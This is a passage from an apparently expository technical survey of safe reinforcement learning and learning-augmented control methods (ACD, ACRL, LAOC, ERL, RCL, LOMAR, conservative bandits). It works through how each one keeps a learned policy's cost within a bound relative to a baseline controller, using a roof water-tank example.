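The bound holds even for the worst draw consistent with these numbers. The baseline's costs would be 4, 3.56 and 1, so the final ceiling would be 1.2 × 8.56 + 0.3 = 10.572. If the learner deviates by 0.712 in round 3, its cost in that round is at most 1 + 0.712 + 0.66 = 2.372, and its total is at most 10.372, which is below the ceiling.

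The remaining 0.2 arises because the published formula leaves out the additive slack b from past rounds when ACD recalculates the allowance from observed costs. Adding it back would raise D₂ from 1.1 to 1.2 and, with the same deviation in round 2, D₃ from 0.712 to 0.912. The omission gives the learner slightly less freedom but doesn't affect safety.

Using the allowance early leaves less room to deviate later. If the learner had used its 0.092 in round 1 and still observed a cost of 4, it could have deviated by only 0.313 in round 2, instead of 0.44. Whether using the allowance early is worthwhile depends on where a deviation earns the most reward, which ACD does not take into account.

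### Learning with the projection in place

Yang and colleagues address that planning problem with a learning algorithm, Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning (ACRL). They point out that ACD creates a new decision problem, because the system responds to the projected action rather than the proposed one. ACRL learns in this new problem, since a policy trained without the projection would not learn to save its allowance for the rounds where it is most useful.

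The learner needs to know more than the system's current state, because the effect of a proposal also depends on Dₕ, and later allowances depend on past costs and deviations. ACRL therefore uses an *augmented state*, which contains xₕ, Dₕ, and every cost and deviation so far in the episode. The rule for updating Dₕ is already known, so the learner only has to learn the system's dynamics.

Each training episode has four steps:

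1. ACRL fits a model to past episodes. Each candidate model is a probability distribution over transition functions, and it predicts the average value of the next state, meaning the reward still to come. ACRL picks the model whose predictions have the smallest total squared error, compared with the values of the states that actually followed.
2. It forms a *confidence set* of all the candidates whose predictions are close enough to those of the best-fitting model.
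3. It plans optimistically by selecting the model in the set that promises the highest reward. Working backwards from the last round, it computes the best proposals under this model, with the projection included in the calculation.
4. It runs the episode through ACD and adds the results to its data.

Optimism leads the learner to explore. If a model predicts a high reward and is right, the learner earns that reward. If the model is wrong, the episode tends to produce data that contradict it, and it eventually drops out of the confidence set. Yang and colleagues prove that the learned policy's reward approaches that of the best policy that uses ACD, which can be lower than the best reward the bound would allow.

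The confidence set contains the true distribution only with high probability. If it doesn't, the learner may plan badly and lose reward, but ACD still enforces the cost bound. The method's main strength is that the operator can rely on this bound even when learning fails.

However, the projection can make learning harder. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* distinguishes between treating the safeguard as part of the environment, as ACRL does, and building it into the policy, so that the policy never selects an unsafe action. When the safeguard is part of the environment, many proposals lead to the same result. If the baseline's action in round 2 of the example is 3, proposals of 4, 5 and 50 all become 3.44 and earn the same reward. ACRL's planning step can choose any of them, but a method that improves a policy by small adjustments gets no indication of which direction is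 better.

The augmented state also grows during the episode. By the last hour of a 24-hour day, it includes 46 past costs and deviations, in addition to the tank level and the allowance. Planning over so many variables becomes impractical, so Yang and colleagues suggest compressing the history into a few features or using methods for partially observed systems. If p(k) = ρᵏ, as in the example, two running totals can replace the history without loss. One is the sum of (1 + λ) ĉᵢ† − cᵢ. The other tracks how far the system may have drifted, and is updated each round by multiplying the old total by ρ and adding the new deviation. The growing state is therefore mainly a problem for baselines with a more complicated perturbation function.

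### A safeguard that doesn't learn

ACD's safe sets don't grow as ACRL collects more data. Their coefficients depend only on the constants the operator supplied, so in the thousandth episode D₁ is still 0.3 and the first permitted deviation is still 0.092.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) also starts from a trusted baseline policy and unknown dynamics. Its algorithm, SOOPER, learns a model of the system and estimates the model's uncertainty. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the learner takes that action and the baseline controls the system afterward. If the total is below a fixed budget, SOOPER carries out the action. Otherwise, the baseline acts. As SOOPER gathers data, the uncertainty shrinks and the estimate falls, so the safeguard allows more of the learner's actions.

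SOOPER also plans optimistically. It trains the learner in a simulation that ends whenever the baseline would have to step in, and then awards a cautious estimate of the reward the baseline would go on to earn. This gives the learner an incentive to find safe plans that do better than handing over control.

The guarantee is weaker in exchange. With a chosen probability, SOOPER keeps the *expected* cost within the budget in every training episode, so an individual episode can still exceed it. Learning a model lets the safeguard relax over time, but SOOPER still needs much of the same prior knowledge at the start. Wendl and colleagues assume known Lipschitz constants, Gaussian noise, and a known bound on the same abstract measure of complexity that Fiedler and colleagues found hard to obtain from engineering knowledge.

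### When the constants are wrong

If the operator sets L_c, L_f, L_π† or p too high, or ε too low, the bound still holds, but the learner can deviate less from the baseline. In the example, setting L_f to 2 when the true value is 1 would reduce the largest allowed deviation from 0.092 to 0.055 in round 1 and from 0.44 to 0.275 in round 2.

Suppose the operator enters L_f = 1 but the true value is 2. The deviation of 0.44 in round 2 can add 1.32 to the cost of round 3, twice what ACD reserved. On the worst draw, the learner finishes with a total of 11.032, above the ceiling of 10.572. The operator could not have detected the error from the observed costs of 4 in the first two rounds, because they are equally consistent with L_f = 1 and L_f = 2.

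Measuring the constants first is difficult. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, point out that estimating a Lipschitz constant requires trying inputs on the real system, and those inputs must already be safe. An operator could collect data while the baseline runs, but the data would cover only the states the baseline visits, and the constants must also hold where the learner might go. Keslin proves that the lower confidence bound approaches the true constant as the number of sampled points grows, but an operator has only a finite sample.

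Fiedler and colleagues also tested SafeOpt, a popular algorithm for the safe tuning task described earlier, with a rule of thumb in place of a theoretically justified safety parameter. SafeOpt's guarantee depends on the width of an uncertainty band around its predictions, which implementations commonly set with a fixed number. With a common choice of 2, SafeOpt tried unsafe settings in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on a test function, even though the Lipschitz constant was slightly overestimated. ACD has no such band, so this figure doesn't predict its failure rate, but it does show that a method with a sound proof can fail often when one of its inputs is a rule of thumb.

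Another approach is to use constants that are valid only near the current state. *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (2025) approximates these local constants and recalculates them at every step, leaving stronger guarantees from global constants to future work. For the tank at a level of 34, the squared distance from 40 has a slope of only 12, while the global constant is 80. But local slopes are less safe for ACD than for a filter that checks only the next step, because ACD has to account for every remaining round, and the level may later move to where the slope is steeper. ACD could use local constants safely only if the operator could prove a limit on how far the state can move.

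### How much stricter the condition is than the bound

Even with perfect constants, ACD's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so ACD rejects some actions that would satisfy the bound.

ACD is this strict partly because it counts the full effect of a deviation immediately. In round 1 of the example, it compares the whole 3.25 per unit with the 0.3 available in that round, although rounds 2 and 3 will each add at least another 0.3. A controller could instead use the same constants to check the bound separately for the end of each round. A deviation of d followed by copying the baseline would then require d ≤ 0.3 after round 1, 2.5d ≤ 0.6 after round 2, and 3.25d ≤ 0.9 after round 3. The largest deviation that passes all three checks is 0.24, more than two and a half times what ACD permits. ACD's stricter test makes the rule simpler but adds no safety, and the extra checks need only simple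 arithmetic.

ACD also adds up the sizes of deviations regardless of direction. If a learner pumps too little in one hour and then pumps more than the baseline would to make up for it, it may end up closer to the baseline's trajectory, but ACD still counts both deviations.

The roof tank shows how tightly these restrictions can limit the learner when combined. Suppose that on the invented day λ = 0.25, b = 0 and the cost is the squared distance of the level from 40. The minimum cost is zero, so D₁ = 0 and the learner has to copy the baseline in the first hour. Because the cost depends only on the level, a deviation in hour h affects only the later hours, and it carries a weight of 80 for each of them. In hour 2, the learner can change the amount pumped by about 5 litres. If it copies the baseline until hour 20, it can change the amount by 530 litres.

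Skipping all 6 cubic metres in hour 20 would have satisfied the bound that day, because demand stayed at 6 cubic metres an hour. Rejecting the skip is still correct, because demand could have been 8 cubic metres an hour from then on, and the learner would have broken the bound by hour 22. But a controller with an exact model of the tank could have pumped about 3 cubic metres less and met the bound for any hourly demand up to 8. ACD permits about a sixth of that reduction. Much of the difference comes from the slope of 80, which applies only when the tank is nearly empty or full.

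In the last hour, ACD is too permissive for an operator who runs the tank every day. The final action only affects levels after midnight, outside the episode, so ACD assigns it zero penalty and the learner can leave the tank at any level, however low. The next episode starts both the learner and the virtual baseline from that level, so the damage never counts against the learner. The operator would need a separate limit on the final level.

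The gap between ACD and the definition is clearest when λ and b are both zero. D₁ is then zero, so the learner must copy the baseline in round 1. In later rounds, R can't be positive because ĉᵢ† never exceeds the observed cost and the unspent allowance is zero, so the learner keeps copying the baseline forever.

The definition does not require this. If the hourly demand on the tank is always between 0.5 and 8 cubic metres, a rule that starts from the same level of 34 but fills towards 41 instead of 40 never costs more than the baseline in any hour. On the invented day it would reduce the total cost from 864 to 611. The rule satisfies the bound with no slack, but ACD would reject it because Lipschitz constants limit only the size of the change in cost a deviation can cause, not its sign. To improve on the baseline with ACD, the operator has to allow some extra cost, even if the intended improvement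 would never incur any.

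## Keeping the bound when the baseline can be simulated alongside

ACD is cautious partly because it has no access to the state the baseline would have reached. On the roof tank, the controller can compute that state exactly by running the simulated copy described earlier on each hour's actual demand. Yang and colleagues use this information in an algorithm called Learning-Augmented Online Control (LAOC), in their 2025 paper on water infrastructure.

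In LAOC's setting, before acting in round h, the controller learns that round's cost function and how its action will change the state. It learns the disturbance, such as the residents' demand, only after acting. For later rounds, it needs to know only two constants. The first, σₓ, bounds how far apart the next states can be when two states one unit apart receive the same action. The second, β, bounds how sharply the cost function curves, and is 2 when the cost is the squared distance from 40. The setting also assumes that costs are never negative.

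The guarantee is anytime competitiveness without additive slack, which means that at every step h, Jₕ ≤ (1 + λ) Jₕ†, where Jₕ and Jₕ† are the learner's and the baseline's costs so far.

### Two simple designs that fail

One way to combine the two policies is a fixed mix, such as 20% of the learned policy's action and 80% of the baseline's. Suppose the learned policy proposes not to pump at all on the invented day. The mix then pumps four-fifths of what the baseline would pump at the current level. The level falls from 34 to 32.8 and then to 32.56, and by hour 3 the total cost is 33% above the baseline's.

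If λ is 0.25, giving the learned policy a 10% share would have kept that day within the bound, but it would fail on other days. Suppose the tank starts at exactly 40 and nobody draws any water. The baseline does nothing and has zero cost, so the bound, which is a multiple of that cost, is also zero. If the learned policy proposes pumping, any fixed share of its proposal raises the level and incurs a cost, which breaks the bound.

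Yang and colleagues prove that if the learned policy may be arbitrarily bad, a fixed mix that gives it a nonzero share can't guarantee the bound for any finite λ. Their proof uses a linear system whose total cost rises at least with the square of the distance from the best actions. To stay within the bound, the mixed action must remain within a limited distance of the best one. Because the shares are fixed, the learned action must also stay within a limited distance, which nothing ensures. The proof measures this distance relative to the lowest attainable cost, which is why the day without demand is a problem even though the pumps have limited capacity.

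Fixed mixing can fail even when both policies work well separately. *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022) shows this for linear systems with at least two state variables and as many independent controls as state variables. For almost any linear controller and any fixed mix, there is a second controller that brings the system to rest by itself but makes the mix unstable.

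For example, let the state be a pair of numbers (a, b). One controller turns it into (4b, 0) each round, and a second turns it into (0, 4a). Either controller alone brings the state to (0, 0) within two rounds, but an equal mix produces (2b, 2a), so the state doubles in size every round.

Li and colleagues' remedy is to give the learned policy a weight that starts at 1 and only decreases, so that control shifts smoothly to a stabilising linear controller. They prove that the state settles if the unknown nonlinear part of the dynamics is small enough. They also tested the method on electric-vehicle charging, with a learned policy trained on data from before the COVID-19 pandemic. After working from home changed the charging patterns, the combination earned an average reward of 1,951, against 1,540 for the learned policy alone. But the stability proof does not guarantee performance relative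 to the baseline, because the controller can perform far worse than the baseline before the state settles.

The second simple design adjusts the mix in each round. It takes the learned action if the total cost through the current round is at most (1 + λ) times the baseline's. Otherwise it moves towards the baseline's action until the bound holds. On the tank, the skipped hour of pumping passes this check because it adds no cost until hour 2. By then the learner's total is 180, which exceeds the bound of 90 whatever the pumps do.

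Yang and colleagues describe the general problem. If the learner has used all its slack and its state differs from the baseline's virtual state, the baseline's next cost may be so low that every action from the learner's state costs more than (1 + λ) times as much. No action is then permitted, and even copying the baseline's action breaks the bound.

### Reserving enough to copy the baseline

LAOC prevents this by charging for the gap between the real and virtual states before it causes any cost. The learner may take an action in round h only if

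Jₕ + qₕ ‖xₕ₊₁ − x†ₕ₊₁‖² ≤ (1 + λ) Jₕ†.

The second term is the reservation. The controller can calculate it before seeing the hour's demand because that demand affects both tanks equally. The gap between them at the end of the hour is therefore the gap at the start plus the difference between the amounts pumped.

To find qₕ, suppose the learner stops deviating and from now on pumps exactly what the baseline pumps in the virtual run. Let a be the distance of the baseline's level from 40 in some later hour, and let s be the gap between the two levels. The learner's distance from 40 is at most a + s, so its cost is at most

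(a + s)² = a² + 2as + s².

The term 2as is awkward because a depends on future demand. But the ceiling rises by (1 + λ)a² in that hour, which leaves λa² to help pay for it. Since (√λ·a − s/√λ)² can't be negative, 2as is at most λa² + s²/λ. Therefore

(a + s)² ≤ (1 + λ)a² + (1 + 1/λ)s².

The first term on the right is the rise in the ceiling, so the learner has to reserve only the second, which doesn't depend on demand. For any nonnegative cost with smoothness β, the same argument gives a reservation of (1 + 1/λ)(β/2)s². The factor 1 + 1/λ is 3 when λ is 0.5 and 11 when λ is 0.1. A smaller λ therefore leaves the learner less room, because it lowers the ceiling and raises the reservation.

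While the learner copies the baseline's actions, the gap grows by a factor of at most σₓ per round. Adding the charge over the H − h rounds that remain gives

qₕ = (1 + 1/λ)(β/2)[1 + σₓ² + σₓ⁴ + … + σₓ^(2(H−h−1))].

The proof that the baseline's action always stays permitted is a short induction. In round 1 both states are the same, so copying the baseline leaves no gap and satisfies the condition. Now suppose the condition held after round h − 1 with a gap of s. If the learner copies the baseline in round h, two things use up slack:

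- The round's cost exceeds the rise in the ceiling by at most (1 + 1/λ)(β/2)s².
- The new gap is at most σₓs, so the new reservation is at most qₕσₓ²s².

These add up to the old reservation, qₕ₋₁s², so the condition also holds after round h. Since a reservation is never negative, the bound holds in every round.

For example, let β = 2, σₓ = 1 and λ = 0.5, so that the learner reserves 3s² for each remaining round. If both policies have accumulated a cost of 4, the ceiling is 6 and the slack is 2. With two rounds left, the learner reserves 6s², which can't exceed 2, so the gap s can be at most 0.58. With five rounds left, it reserves 15s², and the largest allowed gap falls to 0.37.

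The worst case uses up the whole reservation. Suppose the learner opens the full gap of 0.58 and then copies the baseline for the last two rounds, in which the baseline's distance from its target is 1.15. In each of those rounds, the baseline's cost is 1.33 and the learner's is 3. The learner's total cost is then 10, which equals the ceiling of 1.5 × 6.67. With any smaller reservation, the learner could have opened a wider gap and broken the bound.

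### The algorithm and the freedom it gives

In each round, LAOC takes these steps:

1. It observes the real state, the cost function and the previous round's disturbance.
2. It updates the virtual state and asks the baseline for an action there.
3. It adds the cost of that action to the baseline's running total.
4. It asks the learned policy for an action and carries it out if the condition holds.
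5. If the condition fails, it replaces the action with one that satisfies it.

For the last step, Yang and colleagues suggest two methods. Projection finds the nearest permitted action, which is efficient when the dynamics are linear. For other systems, LAOC can mix the learned action with the baseline's and solve for the weight at which the condition holds with equality. Unlike with the fixed mix, a safe action is always available, because a weight of zero on the learned policy satisfies the condition.

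LAOC gives the learner far more freedom on the tank than ACD. On the invented day with λ = 0.25, ACD allowed no deviation in hour 1 and about 5 litres in hour 2. LAOC would allow 280 litres in hour 1 or, if the learner waited, 400 litres in hour 2. After copying the baseline until hour 20, the learner could pump 3 cubic metres less under LAOC and 0.53 cubic metres less under ACD.

There are three reasons for the difference. First, LAOC's reservation grows with the square of the gap, so small gaps require little, while ACD has to use the steepest slope anywhere in the tank. Second, LAOC reserves only for the current gap, so a learner that makes up for an earlier deviation frees the whole reservation. Third, LAOC uses the baseline's cost, so the learner gains slack by doing better than the baseline. In the example above, if the learner's total were 3 instead of 4, the slack would be 3 and the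 permitted gap with two rounds left would rise from 0.58 to 0.71.

However, LAOC's reservation, like ACD's limit, does not depend on the direction of the gap. On the invented day, pumping one extra cubic metre in hour 1 would bring the level closer to 40 and reduce the cost. LAOC would still reserve for 23 hours of possible damage, and would allow the extra pumping only if λ were about 1.2 or higher.

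The fallback also doesn't use the baseline's ability to correct errors. The learner copies the amounts pumped in the virtual run, which on the tank preserves the gap between the two water levels for the rest of the day. If it applied the baseline's rule to its own water level, and the pumps had unlimited capacity, it would need to reserve for only one hour and could deviate by about 1.3 cubic metres in hour 1 instead of 0.28. With the limited pumps of the invented day, the gap might never close, so the larger reservation is justified. Copying the amounts also spares the operator from having to establish how quickly two runs of the baseline converge, which ACD requires.

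The amount LAOC must reserve depends heavily on σₓ. If gaps halve every round, the bracket in the formula for qₕ never exceeds 1.33, however long the episode. If they stay the same size, the bracket equals the number of rounds left. If they grow by 20% per round, it is about 14,000 with 24 rounds left. An unstable system therefore leaves the learner almost no freedom early in a long episode.

Yang and colleagues' full formula contains two constants, C₁ and C₂, both set to 1 in the calculations above. C₁ multiplies the whole reservation, and C₂ multiplies each σₓ². Higher values make the learner hold back more slack now so that it has more room to deviate later. Yang and colleagues recommend C₁ = 1 + 1/√(1+λ), which minimises their bound on the reward lost to the safeguard. For λ = 0.5 this is about 1.82, which would reduce the gap permitted when two rounds are left from 0.58 to 0.43.

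### Earlier reservations

Three of LAOC's creators had already used reservations in papers on simpler problems, where the only link between rounds was a cost for changing the action or a limit on capacity. These papers call the baseline an expert.

In *Robustified Learning for Online Optimization with Memory Costs*, Li, Yang and Ren (2023) consider a grid operator who chooses how much energy to produce each hour. The operator incurs one cost for missing demand and another for changing the production level. Their method, expert-robustified learning (ERL), keeps the total cost to at most λ times the expert's plus a constant B.

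Suppose that production starts at 10, and that each unit of mismatch and each unit of change costs 1. Demand is 14 in the first hour and 10 in the second. The expert stays at 10, for costs of 4 and 0. With λ = 1.5 and B = 0, the ceiling is 6 in both hours. If the learner moves to 13 in the first hour, it spends 3 on the change and 1 on the mismatch, for a total of 4, which is within the ceiling. In the second hour, staying at 13, returning to 10 or moving anywhere in between costs another 3, and any other level costs more. The learner's total is then at least 7, so no action keeps it within the ceiling.

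ERL reserves the distance between the learner's production level and the expert's. At level 13, the cost plus the reservation is 4 + 3 = 7, so ERL rejects the move. At level 12, the total is 4 + 2 = 6, which is just acceptable, and the learner can still return to the expert's level within the bound. Reserving this distance is enough because, by the triangle inequality, jumping to the expert's next level costs at most the distance to the expert's current level plus the cost of the expert's own move. After that jump the two are at the same level, so ERL needs no sum over the remaining rounds and no factor of 1 + 1/λ.

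Li and colleagues extend the method to costs that depend on several past actions. For example, if a robot is penalised for acceleration, each position affects the penalty in the next two rounds. Leaving the expert's path by one unit may add up to 2 units of cost in the next round and 1 in the round after, so ERL reserves 3 units.

*Robust Learning for Smoothed Online Convex Optimization with Feedback Delay* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) covers squared costs and delayed information. A landing drone, for instance, may receive its target's velocity only after a delay. The triangle inequality doesn't hold for squared distances, so the paper's algorithm, robustness-constrained learning (RCL), uses the same kind of inequality as LAOC. The factor in RCL's inequality is 1 + 1/λ₀, with a recommended λ₀ of √(1+λ) − 1. This equals LAOC's 1 + 1/λ multiplied by the recommended C₁.

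RCL keeps two reservations, one for future switching costs and one for costs already incurred but not yet known. For example, if the cost of a round is the squared distance from an unseen target, λ is 1, and the learner is one unit from the expert, RCL reserves about 3.4 until the target becomes known. If the expert hit the target exactly, the learner's true cost is 1, and RCL releases the other 2.4.

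Li, Yang and Ren, in *Learning for Edge-Weighted Online Bipartite Matching with Robustness Guarantees*, apply the idea to rewards. In online matching, visitors to a website arrive one at a time, and the learner must immediately assign each to an advertiser or to nobody. Each advertiser accepts a limited number of visitors. Their algorithm, LOMAR, must keep the total reward above a fraction ρ of the expert's, minus a constant B.

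LOMAR switches between the two policies instead of mixing their actions, because a match can't be split. Suppose an advertiser will accept one more visitor, who could be worth up to 10. The learned policy would assign the current visitor, worth 5, while the expert would wait. If ρ is 0.6 and B is 0, the match passes a check of the rewards so far, because the expert has earned nothing. If a visitor worth 10 then arrives, the expert earns 10, so the learned policy needs at least 6, but it has no capacity left and stays at 5.

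To avoid this, LOMAR counts, for each advertiser, how many more places the learner would have used than the expert has. It multiplies each excess by the most a visitor could be worth to that advertiser and adds the results to the expert's reward before applying ρ. Here the match would have to be worth at least 6, so LOMAR follows the expert and waits. If the maximum value is unknown, LOMAR treats it as infinite, so the learner may never use more of an advertiser's capacity than the expert has.

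Li and colleagues contrast these methods with conservative exploration, in which a learner gathers data while keeping its cumulative reward close to a baseline's. Such rules check only the reward earned so far. In the matching problem, this would not be enough even if the learner knew every reward function, because an early match can remove a later option that the expert still has.

The meaning of λ changes between these papers, so their numbers aren't directly comparable:

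| Method | Guarantee | Meaning of λ |
|---|---|---|
| LAOC and RCL | Cost at most (1 + λ) times the baseline's | The extra fraction; 0.4 allows 40% more |
| ERL | Cost at most λ times the baseline's, plus B | The whole multiplier; 1.4 allows 40% more |
| LOMAR | Reward at least ρ times the baseline's, minus B | The baseline's own ratio to the offline optimum |
| Li and colleagues' 2022 mixing method | Stability | The weight on the learned policy |

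The constant B is a single allowance for the whole episode, unlike the per-round slack b.

### Training with the safeguard in place

The guarantee holds for any learned policy, but the reward depends on how well that policy works with the safeguard. A policy trained without the safeguard may let the tank run down while electricity is expensive, then refill it later. If the safeguard blocks some of these actions, the rest may no longer make sense together. In problems with switching costs, the controller may incur one switching cost moving towards the learned policy's choice and another when the safeguard pulls it back.

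ERL, RCL and a fine-tuned version of LAOC therefore train with the safeguard switched on. They run whole past episodes, add up the costs of the resulting actions, and differentiate the total with respect to the policy's parameters. The derivative must account for both the projection and its effect on later rounds, since the cost so far determines how much slack is left.

With a single pump, training has to account for how an action affects later rounds. As with ACD, a round in which the safeguard cuts back the proposal gives no direct indication of how to improve it. But an earlier action that was within the limits affected how much slack remained, and training can use that connection to teach the policy when to save slack.

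LOMAR is harder to train because its switch is all or nothing. Early in training, the learned policy chooses poorly and the expert overrides nearly all of its choices. The policy then receives good rewards for decisions it didn't make, so it learns little. During training, Li and colleagues replace the switch with a probability of following the learned policy, which rises smoothly with the margin by which the condition holds. At first, the policy can explore even when the margin is negative, but they gradually make the probability behave more like the real switch. The deployed algorithm uses the hard switch, so the guarantee is unaffected.

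The benefit of this training varies considerably. In Li and colleagues' energy-scheduling tests with λ = 1.4, a policy trained with the safeguard had an average cost of 1.39 times the offline optimum. A policy trained alone and then placed behind the same safeguard averaged 1.70, worse than the expert's 1.53. The learned policy without any safeguard averaged 1.45, so the policy trained with the safeguard beat both the expert and the unguarded policy. Training with the value of λ used in testing also helped. When the test used λ = 1.2, a policy trained with 1.2 averaged 1.46, compared with 1.48 for one trained with 1.4.

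Li and colleagues found a similar advantage for RCL in managing batteries at charging stations. With λ = 1, training with the safeguard reduced the average from 1.24 to 1.11 times the offline optimum. With λ = 0.6, the average fell only from 1.48 to 1.47, probably because the tight bound left the learned policy little influence either way. LOMAR's improvement was small throughout. In movie-recommendation tests with ρ = 0.4, the average reward was 12.36 with switching-aware training and 12.32 without it, while the expert earned 11.00.

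## The case for a statistical bound that the learner earns as it goes

ACD and LAOC both rely on constants that must hold in every case. In *conservative exploration*, the learner instead estimates what it doesn't know from its own data, with a small chance that the estimates are wrong. This approach began with the multi-armed bandit, a learning problem without a state. In each round, the learner picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a random reward. Each arm has a fixed average reward, which the learner can discover only by trying the arm. Reward here is cost with the sign reversed, so the guarantee sets a minimum reward instead of a maximum cost.

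Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, introduce the problem with a fictional company that earns money from clicks on its landing page. The company suspects that other designs would earn more than its current one, but it needs cash and can't afford to be more than 10% behind its usual revenue at any time. The current page is the default arm, with average reward μ₀. There are K alternatives, with unknown averages between 0 and 1. If mₛ is the average reward of the arm chosen in round s, the learner must satisfy

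m₁ + m₂ + … + mₜ ≥ (1 − α) μ₀ t, for every round t,

with probability at least 1 − δ. The fraction α has the role that λ had for costs, and is 0.1 for the company. The probability δ covers all rounds together. Because the sum counts average rewards instead of the clicks the page actually received, an unlucky afternoon doesn't break the bound.

### Banking reward before exploring

The learner earns μ₀ in each round it shows the default page, while the floor rises by only (1 − α)μ₀. The difference, αμ₀, is *banked reward*, which the learner can later risk on an alternative.

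Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, checks whether the bank is large enough before each trial. It builds on UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard bandit algorithm that keeps a confidence interval for each arm's average and plays the arm whose interval has the highest upper end. If that arm isn't good, trying it soon shows this. Before playing the arm, Conservative UCB computes a pessimistic total, counting default rounds at μ₀ and every trial, including the proposed one, at the lower end of its arm's current interval. The learner tries the arm if this total reaches the floor and otherwise plays the default.

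Suppose μ₀ = 0.5, α = 0.1 and there is one new page. The floor rises by 0.45 per round. At first the learner knows nothing about the new page, so the lower end of its interval is 0.

| Round | Pessimistic total if the learner tries the new page | Floor | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | Default |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Default |
| 9 | 4.0 | 4.05 | Default |
| 10 | 4.5 | 4.5 | New page |
| 11 | 4.5 | 4.95 | Default |
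| 20 | 9.0 | 9.0 | New page |

While the lower end stays at 0, the new page gets one round in ten, much like a test on 10% of the company's traffic. After 400 rounds the learner has tried it 40 times. If the lower end then rises to 0.3, the learner revalues all 40 trials at 0.3 each, which puts its pessimistic total 12 units above the floor. Each further trial uses 0.15 of that margin, so the learner can show the new page 80 times in a row. Once the lower end passes 0.45, each trial adds to the margin and the learner no longer needs the default.

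The guarantee holds whenever every interval contains the true average, because the true total is then at least the pessimistic one. Wu and colleagues make the intervals wide enough to contain the true averages in all rounds with probability 1 − δ. A learner that doesn't know μ₀ can estimate it with another confidence interval, and its regret stays of the same order.

### Why the price of caution stays fixed

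A simpler plan, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, is to play the default until the learner has built up enough budget to cover all the regret UCB could incur, and then explore freely. Ignoring constants and logarithms, UCB's regret over n rounds with K alternatives is at most about √(Kn), which is 200 for four alternatives and 10,000 rounds. If each play of the default adds 0.05 to the budget, the learner has to play it 4,000 times before its first trial. For a million rounds, it would have to play the default 40,000 times.

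Conservative UCB's regret is at most of order

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where L depends on δ and grows at most logarithmically with n. The first term is UCB's ordinary regret, and the second is the price of caution. Apart from L, this price doesn't depend on the number of rounds. In the example K/(αμ₀) is 80, whether the learner runs for a day or a decade.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, give an argument that explains why. Suppose an unconstrained learner has regret of at most C√m after m exploratory rounds, and the best arm earns Δ₀ more per round than the default. Always playing the best arm would gain Δ₀ + αμ₀ on the floor in each round. The learner's shortfall against the floor is therefore at most

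C√m − (Δ₀ + αμ₀)m.

The square-root term is larger at first, but the linear term soon overtakes it. The shortfall never exceeds C²/(4(Δ₀ + αμ₀)), so the learner has to accumulate only that much. BudgetFirst accumulates more than it needs because it covers the regret of the whole run, although most of that regret comes when the learner is already well above the floor.

With C = √K, K = 4 and Δ₀ = 0.1, the shortfall peaks at 6.7 after about 44 exploratory rounds. The learner needs 133 default rounds to cover it, compared with BudgetFirst's 4,000. Each of these rounds earns 0.1 less than the best arm would, so the price is about 13 units of reward. In general it is of order

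KΔ₀ / (αμ₀(αμ₀ + Δ₀)),

which is never more than K/(αμ₀) and is small when the default is nearly optimal. If Δ₀ were 0.01, the learner would need 333 default rounds, but they would cost only 3.3 units.

No algorithm that respects the floor can avoid this extra regret entirely. Wu and colleagues prove that for any such algorithm, there is a set of arms on which its expected regret is at least the larger of K/(51.5αμ₀) and √(Kn)/7.2. The learner has to try an arm about 1/(4Δ²) times to tell whether it is better or worse than the default by a small gap Δ. If all K arms are worse by Δ, testing them loses K/(4Δ) in total reward. The floor allows a total loss of αμ₀n, and the tests would use up all of it when Δ = K/(4αμ₀n). A learner that skips tests to stay above the floor may miss an arm that is better by Δ, and would then lose Δ in every round, or K/(4αμ₀) over the whole run.

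This lower bound applies even if the company checks the floor only once, at the end. Checking it in every round therefore doesn't worsen the best achievable order of regret, although it can matter in practice. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, the Unbalanced MOSS algorithm had low regret because it was free to explore in the early rounds, but it fell below the floor in those rounds.

The baseline constraint may add more regret if rewards don't come from fixed distributions. When an adversary chooses the rewards, Wu and colleagues' algorithm incurs extra regret of order K/(αμ₀)², up to logarithmic factors. They leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid the square.

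### Many options, and estimates that are too pessimistic

A bandit algorithm that learns about each arm separately is of little use to a website with thousands of items. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) describes each option by d features, such as properties of an advertisement and of the visitor. The expected reward is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights. The learner keeps a set of weights consistent with the data and tries the most promising option only if the total reward would reach the floor even under the worst weights in the set. The reward lost to caution grows with d², up to logarithms, not with the number of options. For a given δ, the number of rounds spent on the baseline has a limit that doesn't depend on the length of the run.

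The experiment used 100 options with four features each, and the tenth-best option as the baseline. Over the first 1,000 rounds, the conservative learner never fell below the floor. The standard version, which does not enforce the floor, fell below it in many rounds, especially when α was small.

In practice these algorithms often wait much longer than the floor requires. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, simulated a version of Conservative UCB that used the true averages to check the floor exactly. Its regret was almost the same as unconstrained UCB's, while the real algorithm's was much higher. Most of the extra regret from being cautious therefore came from loose estimates of the banked reward.

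Garcelon and colleagues estimate past reward from what the learner actually received, minus a margin for luck, instead of assuming the worst weights for every past trial. When the most promising option fails the test, their learner plays the most promising option that passes instead of going straight to the baseline. They also study a looser rule, under which a manager checks the floor only every few days. The learner can then fall behind between checks as long as it recovers in time, and its regret approaches that of an unconstrained learner as the checks become rarer. This rule would suit a utility judged on its monthly bill.

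### Systems with a state

In a bandit, the baseline earns its usual reward whenever the learner returns to it, but in a controlled system its reward also depends on the state the learner left behind. For example, a baseline that takes over a nearly empty tank can take hours to start earning any reward.

In their paper on reinforcement learning, Garcelon and colleagues rejected a floor on actual rewards as impossible. Their condition instead compares the *expected* total reward of the sequence of policies the learner has run with what the baseline would have earned from the same starting state. The learner must satisfy this condition at all times with high probability.

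Their algorithm estimates the system's transitions and rewards, with confidence intervals around both. It divides time into phases, and at the start of each phase it does the following:

1. It finds the policy that would earn the most under the most favourable model consistent with the data.
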